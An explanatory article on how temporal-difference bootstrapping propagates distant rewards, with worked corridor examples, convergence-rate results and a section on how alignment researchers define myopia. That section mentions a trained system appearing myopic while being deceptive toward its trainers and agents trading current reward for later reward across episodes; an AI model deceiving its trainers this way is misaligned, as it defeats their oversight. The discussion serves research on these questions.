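# How temporal-difference bootstrapping carries long-range value into short-horizon updates

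## Rewards, discounting and the one-step update

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. A TD learner estimates how much reward will follow each situation, and corrects each estimate by comparing it with the one it makes a step later. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already did this with board positions. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, separated the method from the larger programs that had used it, named it and proved the first results about it. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, call it the idea most central and novel to the subject.

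### States, rewards and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step, the learner is in some state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward r, which is a single number, and moves to a next state s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The learner chooses actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Some tasks divide into episodes, such as single games of chess with a reward of 1 for a win, while others continue indefinitely.

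What the learner tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, each later reward multiplied by a further factor of the discount factor γ:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 only the first reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such a learner "myopic". In one of their exercises, a learner at a junction chooses between two loops. The left loop gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back, while the right loop gives 0 immediately and then 2. Always going left has a return of 1/(1−γ²) and always going right has a return of 2γ/(1−γ²), so right is better whenever γ exceeds one half. A learner with γ = 0 always goes left and collects half the reward it would get by always going right.

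For any γ below 1, 1/(1−γ) is a convenient measure of how far ahead rewards carry substantial weight, and researchers commonly call it the effective horizon. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) explains the name by the fact that this quantity is proportional to the number of steps over which a reward loses half its weight. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps and the halving takes about 69. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10 steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later than another has about 37% of the earlier one's weight.

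### Values and the Bellman equation

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. A state can give no reward itself and still have a high value because of the rewards that usually follow. Values depend on the policy, since changing how the learner acts later changes the expected return from the present state.

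Values at neighbouring states constrain each other. To see how, split the return into its first reward and the rest:

G = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …) = r₁ + γG′

Here G′ is the return from the next state. Now average over everything that can happen from s under the policy. The average of G is V(s), by definition. The average of G′, given the next state s′, is V(s′), because under the Markov condition it makes no difference how the learner got there. So, with E for the average,

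V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation, which is easy to check on a 25-square grid from Sutton and Barto. The learner moves at random, with γ = 0.9. Two special squares give rewards of 10 and 5, and bumping into the edge gives −1. The centre square has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. No move out of the centre gives a reward, so all of the centre's value comes through its neighbours. It equals 0.9 times their average value, which is 0.675, or 0.7 after rounding.

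The same split gives Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)], where a′ is the next action. Under the best possible policy the next action is the best one available, and the equation for its values, Q\*, has a maximum in it:

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)], with the maximum over a′

A learner that had Q\* could make the best long-run choice without looking ahead, by looking up the value of each action available in its current state and taking the action with the largest. Q\* makes the long-term return, in Sutton and Barto's phrase, "locally and immediately available".

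### Learning from whole returns and learning from one step

Solving the Bellman equation directly takes the probabilities of every next state and reward, and a learner usually lacks them. It has only its experience. The straightforward way to use that is Monte Carlo learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

The learner waits until the episode ends, computes the return G observed after s, and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards G. α is called the learning rate. The target of an update is the number it moves the estimate towards, which here is G.

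TD(0), the one-step method, changes the target:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learner takes one step, adds the reward to the discounted estimate for the state it has reached, and moves the old estimate towards that sum, called the target. The TD error is the target minus the old estimate. *Learning to Play* (2026) writes the rule as a weighted average, α[r + γV(s′)] + (1−α)V(s), so at a learning rate of 1 the target replaces the old estimate.

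The target r + γV(s′) approximates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation in two ways. It uses one observed step instead of the average over all possible steps, and it bootstraps, meaning that it uses the learner's current estimate of the value of s′ instead of the true value.

Sutton's example is a weatherman who forecasts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he gives a 50% chance and on Tuesday 75%. A conventional method waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers Monday's forecast depending on whether it rained. A TD method raises it on Tuesday, because Tuesday's forecast is higher. With no discounting and no reward before Saturday, the TD error is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Tuesday's forecast is then corrected toward Wednesday's, and so on through the week. Only Friday's forecast is corrected using Saturday's actual weather.

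TD learning corrects a forecast with a later forecast instead of waiting for the outcome. Sutton defends this with the example of a board game in which a player knows that a certain position leads to a loss nine times in ten. The player reaches a new position, moves from it into the bad one, and wins anyway. Learning from the outcome would rate the new position as winning, while TD learning would rate it as bad, which is the better guess because the win came from later luck. This argument assumes the Markov condition, under which the chance of winning from a position does not depend on how the player reached it. Sutton also gives a case that breaks this condition. If the bad position always leads to a win when reached from the new one, learning from the outcome gives the better estimate.

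*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trade-off in terms of bias and variance. A full return is right on average but varies widely because it adds up the randomness of every later step. The one-step target varies much less because it contains only one random reward and one random transition, but it is biased as long as the estimate V(s′) is wrong.

An example from Sutton and Barto with eight short episodes shows what the learner gains by accepting that bias. Six episodes start in state B and end immediately with a reward of 1. One starts in B and ends with a reward of 0. The last starts in state A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and then ends with another 0. Six of the eight visits to B were followed by a reward of 1, so the estimated value of B is 3/4. For A, Monte Carlo learning settles on 0, the only return observed from that state. TD(0), run over the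 same data until its estimates stop changing, settles on 3/4 because A led to B, so its estimate for A also uses the seven episodes that never visited A.

Sutton and Barto describe TD methods as learning "a guess from a guess". For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, the estimates still converge to the true values. Sutton proved in 1988 that they do so on average if α is small enough, and others later proved convergence with probability 1 for learning rates that shrink on a suitable schedule. Methods between TD(0) and Monte Carlo learning, such as n-step returns and TD(λ), rely more on observed rewards and less on the estimate than TD(0) does.

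### Sarsa and Q-learning

TD(0) as it stands only predicts. To choose actions without a model of the environment, a learner can apply the same update to Q. Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, is the direct translation:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The target uses the action a′ that the learner really takes next, and the name spells out the five ingredients s, a, r, s′, a′. Q-learning, from Watkins in 1989, differs in one term:

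Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The Q-learning target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the learner takes it. Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning it learns the value of one policy from data gathered by another.

In another of Sutton and Barto's grids, the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and the learner explores by acting at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route and follows it, but random actions occasionally send it off the cliff. Sarsa's targets include the effect of those random actions, so it learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward per episode. Both methods use one-step updates, but they learn different long-range values because Q-learning's bootstrapped term estimates the return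 from acting greedily afterwards, while Sarsa's estimates the return from continuing to explore.

### The corridor

The smallest case in which value has to propagate is a corridor, a line of states numbered from left to right. Stepping out of the last state gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0. In the simplest version, each episode starts in state 1 and the only action is a step to the right, so the only task is to predict the values. The true value of a state is γᵏ, where k is the number of states between it and the exit. With five states and γ = 0.9, state 5 has a value of 1, state 4 has a value of 0.9, and state 1 has a value of 0.9⁴, or 0.6561. In a corridor of 100 states, state 1 would have a value of about 0.37 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9.

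Take the five-state corridor, set every estimate to 0, and run TD(0) with a learning rate of 1.

In the first episode, the step from state 1 to state 2 has the target 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so V(1) stays at 0. The next three steps also change nothing. The step out of state 5 has the target 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, because no reward can follow the end of an episode, so V(5) becomes 1.

In the second episode, states 1, 2 and 3 again have targets of 0. The state after state 4 now has a value of 1, so the target for state 4 is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and V(4) becomes 0.9. V(3) does not change yet, because the learner passed through state 3 before V(4) changed.

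In the third episode state 3 gets its turn, with the target 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

| | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) | V(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After episode 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| True values | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Sutton described the same pattern in 1988 for a sequence that the learner sees repeatedly: "the change works back an additional step with each presentation". A smaller learning rate would shrink each change, but the changes would still reach one state further back per episode.

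Monte Carlo learning, also with a learning rate of 1, would have filled in all five values correctly after the first episode. The two methods are closer than that makes them look. If the estimates stand still during an episode, the Monte Carlo error at a state is exactly the discounted sum of the TD errors from there on:

G − V(s₁) = δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + …

where δ₁ is the TD error of the first step, δ₂ that of the second, and so on. In the first episode of the corridor the first four TD errors are 0 and the fifth is 1, so the Monte Carlo correction to state 1 is 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.6561. TD(0) applies that same error of 1 to state 5 and to no other state.

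After three episodes, state 3 has the correct value for a reward that comes on the third step from there. The update that produced this value, 0.81, used one observed reward of 0 and one stored estimate. Every TD(0) update uses only these two inputs, however long the corridor is. If each update covers a single step, where does the information about distant consequences come from?

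## What "short horizon" can mean for a learner

The information about distant consequences comes from the stored estimate: the 0.9 at state 4 already depended on the reward at the exit. To call such a learner "short-horizon" is right about its updates and wrong about its values. The phrase has at least four meanings:

- The *objective horizon* is how far ahead the objective counts rewards. Either γ or a fixed number of steps sets it.
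- The *target length* is how many observed rewards enter one target. It is 1 for TD(0), and for Monte Carlo learning it is every reward left in the episode.
- The *value reach* is how far away a reward can be and still affect the learned value here.
- *Lookahead* is how far ahead the trained system itself reasons when it picks an action.

A learner with a table of Q\* for γ = 0.99 has a long value reach and no lookahead. A model can also have an objective horizon of one step and still look far ahead. Suppose it gets a single score for each chess move it names, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the score. It might well search twenty moves ahead to find the move that scores best.

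### Changing a distant reward

To test value reach exactly, we pick a state s and a reward that comes d steps after the next reward. We raise that later reward by one unit, hold the policy fixed, train until the estimates stop changing, and measure the change in V(s).

Adding a reward of 1 that comes d steps after state s raises the true value V(s) by γᵈ, because the return G weights that reward by γᵈ. With γ = 0.99 and d = 100, the increase is about 0.37. With γ = 0, it is zero for any d above 0. If the path is random, the increase is multiplied by the probability of reaching the reward.

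One-step updates reach the same answer. If the exit reward in the five-state corridor rises from 1 to 2, V(5) settles at 2, V(4) at 1.8, and V(1) at 1.3122. V(1) increases by 0.6561, or 0.9⁴, even though none of its updates contains the new reward.

Longer targets do not change this. An n-step target consists of n observed rewards followed by a bootstrapped estimate, and the matching equation is

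V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)]

where sₙ is the state n steps on. Substituting the Bellman equation into itself n − 1 times gives this equation, so the true values satisfy it for every n. They are also its only solution, as *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) notes. If there were two solutions, the largest gap between them could be at most γⁿ times itself, and so would have to be 0. In the altered corridor, a three-step target for V(1) contains three rewards of 0 and the estimate 0.9³ × 1.8, which is again 1.3122.

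Target length therefore has no effect on the TD fixed point, the estimates at which the average update is zero, but it does affect the estimates during training. A half-trained learner can have a much shorter value reach than its objective horizon. After three episodes of one-step updates, for example, V(1) was still 0, so the test would have shown no response.

The result also depends on having a table with one entry per state and data from the policy whose values the learner is estimating. The source of the data matters on the cliff-edge grid, where one-step Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route even though it sometimes falls while exploring. A ten-step target with no correction for exploration would include the penalties for some of those falls, so the learned values would depend on n.

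Without a table, states have to share parameters. Suppose states 4 and 5 of the original corridor share a single estimate w, and each episode starts in state 4. The one-step targets are 0.9w for state 4 and 1 for state 5, and w settles at their average, about 0.909. With two-step targets it settles at 0.95. Raising the exit reward by one unit raises w by about 0.909 with one-step targets and 0.95 with two-step targets, whereas the true values of states 4 and 5 would rise by 0.9 and 1.

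Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* covers TD(λ) with linear approximation, where the estimated value is a weighted sum of state features. TD(λ) mixes targets of different lengths, from one-step targets at λ = 0 to whole returns at λ = 1. On-policy, it converges with probability 1, but the limit depends on λ. The error at that limit is at most (1−λγ)/(1−γ) times the error of the best approximation the features allow. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 for λ = 0, about 11 for λ = 0.9, and 1 for λ = 1. These are upper bounds, and the actual error may be far smaller. If the features can represent the true values exactly, as a table can, the limit is the same for every λ.

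Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also showed that TD(0) can diverge when the learner samples states in different proportions than the policy visits them. For any such sampling, there is some problem and some set of features on which TD(0) diverges, leaving no settled estimates to test.

### Fixed-horizon TD

Discounting shrinks the weight of distant rewards but never cuts them off. De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that does cut them off. Sutton had described the procedure in 1988 without testing it, because its cost grows with the horizon. The learner keeps a separate value function Vʰ for each number of steps h, up to a final horizon H, and Vʰ(s) estimates the sum of the next h rewards only:

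Vʰ(s) ← Vʰ(s) + α[r + γVʰ⁻¹(s′) − Vʰ(s)], with V⁰ = 0 in every state

V¹ learns from the immediate reward alone. V² learns from the immediate reward plus V¹ at the next state, and in general Vʰ learns from the immediate reward plus Vʰ⁻¹ at the next state. The learner still bootstraps, and each target contains one observed reward, but the chain of estimates ends at V⁰, which is fixed. In the tabular case, a unit of reward d steps after the next one adds γᵈ to the learned Vʰ if d is less than h, and 0 otherwise.

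In the corridor, V³ settles at 0, 0, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for states 1 to 5. TD(0) has the same estimates after its third episode. With more episodes, TD(0)'s estimates for states 2 and 1 also rise above 0, but V³ does not change.

Because the sum is finite, γ can be 1 even in a task that never ends. Only rewards inside the window then count, all with full weight. With γ below 1, the gap between Vʰ and the ordinary value is at most γʰR/(1−γ), where R is the size of the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.99, an ordinary value can reach 100R, and the gap can reach about 37R for h = 100 but only about 0.7R for h = 500.

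The n-step version shows most clearly that target length and objective horizon are separate settings. With H = 100 and ten observed rewards per target, the learner needs only V¹⁰, V²⁰ and so on up to V¹⁰⁰. De Asis and colleagues count 19 operations per time step for this, instead of 100. The target length has increased from 1 to 10, but the objective horizon is still 100 steps.

| Learner (table, on-policy, fully trained) | Rewards the objective counts | Observed rewards per target | Change in V(s) for one unit of reward at d = 100 |
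|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0), γ = 0.99 | all, discounted | 1 | 0.37 |
| Ten-step targets, γ = 0.99 | all, discounted | 10 | 0.37 |
| Monte Carlo, γ = 0.99 | all, discounted | all | 0.37 |
| TD(0), γ = 0 | the next one | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed-horizon TD, H = 50, γ = 1 | the next 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed-horizon TD, H = 200, γ = 1 | the next 200 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten observed rewards with no estimate after them, γ = 0.99 | the next 10, discounted | 10 | 0 |

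De Asis and colleagues wanted the method mainly for its stability, since no value function bootstraps from itself. They tested it on Baird's counterexample, a seven-state problem where every reward is 0. Ordinary off-policy TD with linear features diverges on this problem. Averaged over 1,000 runs with H = 100, the weights swung widely at first and then settled on the correct values.

Another of their experiments used a maze where a random move replaces the chosen one 75% of the time, and compared cut-offs of 8, 16, 32 and 48 steps with discount factors that had the same effective horizons. A cut-off of 16 steps gave much shorter episodes than the longer cut-offs, and 8 steps did badly, while the four discount factors gave similar results to one another. De Asis (2024), in *Explorations in the Foundations of Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, interprets this as support for the view that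 discounting includes considerable information from beyond the nominal horizon. Indeed, at γ = 0.938, which has an effective horizon of 16 steps, about 36% of the total weight falls on rewards after the sixteenth.

The cut-off is exact only when the values are stored in a table. If states 4 and 5 of the corridor share an estimate, V¹ settles at 0.5, the average of 0 and 1, so the one-step value of state 4 responds to a reward on the second step. The shared parameter carries this information from one state to the other; bootstrapping plays no part, since V⁰ is 0.

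Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has only a fixed dataset, use "horizon reduction" for several of these quantities without distinguishing them. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) treats n-step returns as a way to reduce the horizon in value learning, although they put more observed rewards into each target. N-step returns reduce the number of bootstrapped estimates between a state and a distant reward. If the reward is 100 steps away, setting n to 10 cuts that number from about 100 to about 10. The paper treats the policy as a separate problem. Even with perfect values, the mapping from states to best actions can get harder to learn as tasks get longer, and splitting the policy into one part that picks subgoals and another that pursues them can help.

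*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the phrase to n-step targets, truncated rollouts, models that process a limited window, and hierarchies. Its main result is that training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from worse ones, even in simple deterministic problems with unlimited data. For example, if a target consists of ten observed rewards with no estimate after them, later rewards cannot affect it. Adding a bootstrapped estimate at the end restores the γᵈ response, at least when values are stored in a table and the data is on-policy.

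### Definitions of myopia in AI alignment

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, use "myopia" for several kinds of short-sightedness. Myopia appeals to them partly because deceiving one's trainers usually means giving up something now for a later gain, which a myopic system would have less reason to do. The *Myopia* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, begins with short-sighted planning, which concerns lookahead. The page's extreme case is an agent that considers only immediate rewards, which concerns objective horizon. The chess model above would be myopic by only one of these standards.

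*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) considers how training assigns credit when a neural network could answer one question slightly worse to make a later question much easier. The gain on the later question strengthens whatever parts of the network answered it well, which need not be the parts that made it easy. The loss on the earlier question counts directly against the trade. So supervised learning tends to discourage such trades, even though nobody designed it to. This claim is about the objective horizon, since each answer gets credit only for its own result.

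Reinforcement learning tracks effects across time, but Demski thought discounting still created a "soft" episode boundary, past which rewards matter so little that they might as well belong to another episode. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. Evan Hubinger, whose notion of myopia Demski was developing, replied that a soft boundary does not rule out a far-sighted system. Such a system could behave almost myopically because its own objective was discounted, or because it was being deceptive. Hubinger was concerned with how far ahead the trained system looks, which the discount factor used in training does not determine.

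Demski then proposed a more formal definition of myopia, in which fₙ(i) is the weight that decision n gives to reward i. Under "absolute" myopia, decision n counts only reward n, as with γ = 0. More broadly, an objective is myopic if decisions weigh rewards inconsistently, so that no single set of weights f(i) fits them all.

Myopia is also a property of the objective, but it has little to do with how far ahead the learner looks. An objective is myopic in this sense if the relative weights of the same future rewards change from one decision to the next. With γ = 0.5, the effective horizon is only two steps, but the objective is not myopic because the relative weights stay the same. For example, every decision up to the tenth gives reward 10 twice the weight of reward 11. A learner that always counts the next 1,000 rewards equally is myopic, because decision 1 gives reward 1,001 no weight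 and decision 2 gives it full weight.

Hubinger considered even absolute myopia too weak. A system that cares only about the accuracy of its next forecast could still choose a forecast that makes itself come true. He wanted an objective over the system's output alone, regardless of its effects, rather than over states of the world or the system's own experience. Demski objected that anyone can rewrite a goal about the world as a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected results. Hubinger answered that the objective function must not evaluate consequences at all. This restricts how the system chooses, so it concerns lookahead, and it is stricter than any setting of γ. Approval feedback has the same difficulty, which underlies both Richard Ngo's criticism of myopic training and the design of MONA, a method that trains each action on an overseer's judgement of it.

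*Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and holds that the training may produce the cognition but does not guarantee it. Its example is a button that gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode's reward ought to press it. But suppose the agent reasons that its predecessor faced the same choice and thinks the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, leaving it with −9 for the current episode, whereas if it refrains, its predecessor probably did too, and it gets 0. It then does better by 9 than an agent that ignores the next episode's penalty and inherits the same penalty from the last.

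Pressing the button is associated with a total of −9, and refraining with a total of 0. The agent therefore doesn't press it, which protects the next episode's reward even though the agent's objective gives that reward no weight. Krueger and colleagues have also reported agents trained at γ = 0 that gave up immediate reward for later reward without such reasoning.

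## How fast value travels backward under one-step updates

With a learning rate of 1, the value of the exit moved back one state per episode in the five-state corridor. Such a high rate is rarely used, because it bases each new estimate on only the latest sample, which is unreliable when rewards or transitions are random. At a lower rate, each update moves a state's estimate only part of the way towards a target based on its neighbour's estimate, which itself reflects only part of the exit's value. The estimates therefore take longer to approach their true values, and we can calculate this delay exactly for the corridor.

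### Counting episodes in the corridor

Let d be the number of steps between a state and the rewarded transition, so the last state has d = 0 and the true value at distance d is γᵈ. As before, every estimate starts at 0 and the learner walks through the corridor once per episode.

Each target contains the next state's estimate from the episode before. With Vₜ(d) for the estimate after t episodes,

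Vₜ(d) = (1−α)Vₜ₋₁(d) + αγVₜ₋₁(d−1)

For the last state the target is simply 1. Now let fₜ(d) be the fraction of the true value that has arrived, Vₜ(d)/γᵈ. Dividing the equation by γᵈ removes the discount factor:

fₜ(d) = (1−α)fₜ₋₁(d) + αfₜ₋₁(d−1), with fₜ(−1) = 1

Coin tosses obey the same equation. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability α and we toss it once per episode. There are two ways to have at least d+1 heads after t tosses. Either the last toss was tails and there were already d+1 heads, or it was heads and there were already at least d. The starting values match too, so

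Vₜ(d) = γᵈ · P(Binomial(t, α) ≥ d+1)

At α = 1 every toss is heads, and the full value arrives after d+1 episodes, as it did in the five-state table. At lower α, the expected number of heads after t episodes is αt, so an estimate reaches half its final size after about (d+1)/α episodes. For d = 50 and α = 0.1, that is about 510 episodes.

| Distance d | True value at γ = 0.99 | Fraction present after 100 episodes, α = 0.1 | Episodes until half is present |
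|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99997 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 57 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 107 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 157 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.0008 | 207 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 507 |

After 100 episodes the learner has nearly learned the values of the last few states, but it has learned practically nothing about the state 50 steps back (d = 50). Any noise in the rewards would swamp the little it has learned there. The value at that state then rises fairly abruptly: about 0.01% of it is present after 300 episodes, 4% after 400, 46% after 500 and 90% after 600.

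The discount factor changes the size of the final estimate but not how long the learner takes to approach it. With γ = 0.9, a learner needs the same 507 episodes to reach half its final estimate at d = 50, even though that final estimate is only about 0.005.

The corridor is also a favourable case, since the learner passes through every state in every episode. If each state had only a one-in-ten chance of an update per episode, independently of the others, the average estimate would follow the same formula with α/10 in place of α. At that rate, d = 50 would take about 5,100 episodes. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a grid that a learner crosses by random moves right and down. The episode ends in the bottom-right corner, with a one-in-five chance of a reward of 1. The first reward came in the fifth episode, and TD(0)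 changed only the estimate of that corner. On its next visit the learner may enter the corner from above or from the left, and TD(0) updates only the neighbour it comes through.

### Learning-rate schedules

The coin-toss argument still works when the learning rate changes over time. In episode k the coin lands heads with probability αₖ, so the expected number of heads is the sum of the learning rates so far. The value at distance d reaches half its final value when that sum is about d+1. Schedules can therefore be compared on the same corridor by how many episodes each takes to reach that sum.

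| Learning rate in episode k | Episodes until half the value is present at d = 50 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 1/(1+(1−γ)k), with γ = 0.99 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 507 |
| from 0.1 down to 0 in a straight line | a run of about 1,000 |
| 1/k⁰·⁸ | about 160,000 |
| 1/k | about 6 × 10²¹ |

The 1/k schedule makes each estimate the plain average of all its targets so far. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes TD(0) in this form. Value travels slowly under this schedule because the early targets came from neighbours whose estimates were still 0, and those targets stay in the average. The sum of the rates grows only like the logarithm of t, so each extra step of distance multiplies the number of episodes needed by about e, or 2.7. The time is therefore exponential in the distance, even in a corridor with no randomness.

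In tasks that never end, 1/(1−γ) takes the place of the distance. If a single state leads back to itself, its target contains its own estimate times γ, so an update multiplies the error by 1 − αₖ(1−γ). With αₖ = 1/k, these factors multiply to roughly k^−(1−γ), so cutting the initial error to a tenth takes about 10¹⁰ updates at γ = 0.9 and about 10¹⁰⁰ at γ = 0.99. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (Wainwright, 2019) uses this calculation to explain why the 1/k schedule fails. With the rescaled rate 1/(1+(1−γ)k), the factors multiply to exactly 1/(1+(1−γ)k), and the same reduction takes 90 updates at γ = 0.9 and 900 at γ = 0.99.

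Theorists found early that Q-learning can converge very slowly when its learning rate decays as 1/t and γ is close to 1. Szepesvari's *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* derived an error that shrinks as 1/t^(R(1−γ)) when that exponent is below one half, where R is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair divided by that of the most common. Even with all pairs equally frequent, the exponent at γ = 0.99 is only 0.01. Even-Dar and Mansour's *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003) proved that convergence time with a 1/t learning rate is exponential in 1/(1−γ), and gave a simple example in which no better analysis could remove the exponential. It also proved that learning rates of 1/t^ω, with ω between one half and 1, make the time polynomial in 1/(1−γ).

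Later work addressed the degree of the polynomial. Wainwright proved a worst-case bound of order 1/(1−γ)⁵ with the rescaled rate. He also ran Q-learning on a five-state problem at discount factors from 0.60 to 0.90, and the time to reach a fixed accuracy grew as 1/(1−γ) to the power 4.03. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) then proved that the worst-case number of samples grows as the fourth power for Q-learning, up to logarithmic factors, and that the third power is enough for TD learning of a fixed policy. Both results hold for rescaled rates and sufficiently small constant rates. Lengthening the effective horizon from 10 steps to 100 therefore multiplies the worst-case number of samples by about 1,000 for TD learning and 10,000 for Q-learning.

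These figures count the samples that bring every estimate within a given error when transitions are random, and many of those samples serve to average out the randomness. They differ from propagation times in the corridor, which grow only linearly with distance at a constant learning rate. Choosing a rate means balancing how well it averages out randomness against how quickly it propagates value. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization* repeats the common criticism that constant rates leave a persistent bias and polynomially decaying rates converge too slowly, and analyses the straight-line schedule in the table as a way to avoid both problems.

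### The order of updates

Much of the delay in the corridor comes from updating states in the order the learner visits them. *ReversedQ* (2026) attributes the lag in episodic Q-learning to this order, in which each step learns from a next-step value that the current episode has not yet changed. The paper's method waits until the episode ends, then runs the updates from last to first.

How much does the reversal gain? In a backward pass, the state at distance d learns from its neighbour's new estimate instead of its old one. Working through the same recursion with that change gives

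Vₜ(d) = γᵈ · P(Binomial(t+d, α) ≥ d+1)

Reversing the update order changes only the number of tosses, from t to t+d, so it saves exactly d episodes. At α = 1, the value at d = 50 is complete after 1 episode instead of 51. At α = 0.1, it reaches half its final level after 457 episodes instead of 507, a saving of about a tenth. With a low learning rate, most of the delay therefore comes from the rate rather than the order.

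*Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) sets α to 1 within each backward pass, explicitly to avoid exponential decay. A single backward pass delivers a fraction αᵈ⁺¹ of the value to distance d, which is 10⁻⁵¹ at α = 0.1 and d = 50.

The method is a form of experience replay, in which the learner stores past transitions and repeats updates on them. DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, draws the stored transitions uniformly at random. The 2018 work illustrates the drawback of random draws with a single stored episode that goes from state 1 to 2 to 3, back to 2, to 3 again and finally to 4, which has the only reward. A backward pass finds the best policy in 5 updates. Random draws have to hit the last transition, then a step from 2 to 3, then the step from 1 to 2, which takes 12.5 draws on average at a learning rate of 1. The gap widens with episode length.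 For a stored corridor of 51 transitions, a backward pass takes 51 updates, while random draws take 2,601 on average, as many as 51 forward passes.

Other methods use the same ordering with ordinary learning rates. *Reverse Experience Replay* (2019) draws batches from memory in reverse order, and notes that in a stochastic environment a state's value depends only partly on the recorded next state. *Experience Replay Using Transition Sequences* (2017) replays whole sequences backward so that large TD errors late in a sequence reach earlier state-action pairs, and mentions that researchers have observed similar reverse replay in animals.

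All of these work along paths the learner has taken. Prioritized sweeping, which Moore and Atkeson introduced in 1993, also uses a learned model of which states lead to which. The learner keeps a queue of states ordered by how much an update would change them. When the estimate at the exit jumps, every state known to lead there joins the queue, then the states that lead to those, and so on. The value can cross the corridor without another episode and reach side branches that the latest episode missed. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe a learner that picks up a key, opens a door and finds a reward. With a model, the learner could also credit a spare key it had left elsewhere. They caution that such models have often been hard to build and use well in complex environments.

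### States that share an estimate

When states share parameters, as they do in a neural network, each update changes many estimates at once. This can make propagation much faster, but the propagated values may be wrong, as they were when states 4 and 5 shared an estimate.

A simple version divides a long corridor into blocks of ten states, gives each block a single estimate, and sets α to 1. The first episode gives the block nearest the exit an estimate of 1. Each later episode moves the value back one block, so the state at d = 50 has a nonzero estimate after 6 episodes instead of 51. At γ = 0.99, that estimate is too high, at 0.95 compared with a true value of 0.61, because the learner discounts once per block rather than once per step, and more episodes do not correct the error.

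Networks generalise less crudely than this, and whether they make value travel backward faster depends on which states they treat as similar. If the start of a task looks nothing like its end, generalising between states may not help much. The binomial formula is at best a rough guide unless values are stored in a table, where it is exact.

### Is the cost exponential in the delay?

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) makes the much stronger claim that the number of updates TD needs grows exponentially with the number of delay steps. This claim is part of the paper's case for its own method, also called RUDDER, which moves delayed reward to the earlier steps that caused it. If the claim is right, one-step methods are impractical at long range, and the corridor result must be a special case.

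They prove this for a learner whose estimates start at 0 and whose only reward, R, comes at the end of the episode. The estimate i steps before the end first changes no earlier than episode i, and this first change has size αⁱ⁺¹R, where α is the learning rate. They exclude α = 1 on the grounds that it would erase all earlier learning. With α below 1, the size of the first change falls exponentially with the delay.

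The formula is the correct binomial result for the first episode in which a state can learn anything, when every toss so far has to be heads. But it gives the size of the first update, while the claim is about the number of updates. The claim would follow only if later updates stayed as small as the first, and they grow very quickly. In the corridor with α = 0.1 and d = 50, the first nonzero estimate is 10⁻⁵¹ of its final size, and one episode later it is 47 times larger. At the initial pace, the estimate would need about 5 × 10⁵⁰ episodes to get halfway to its final size, but it needs only 507. That is about (d+1)²/α single updates, which is quadratic in the distance.

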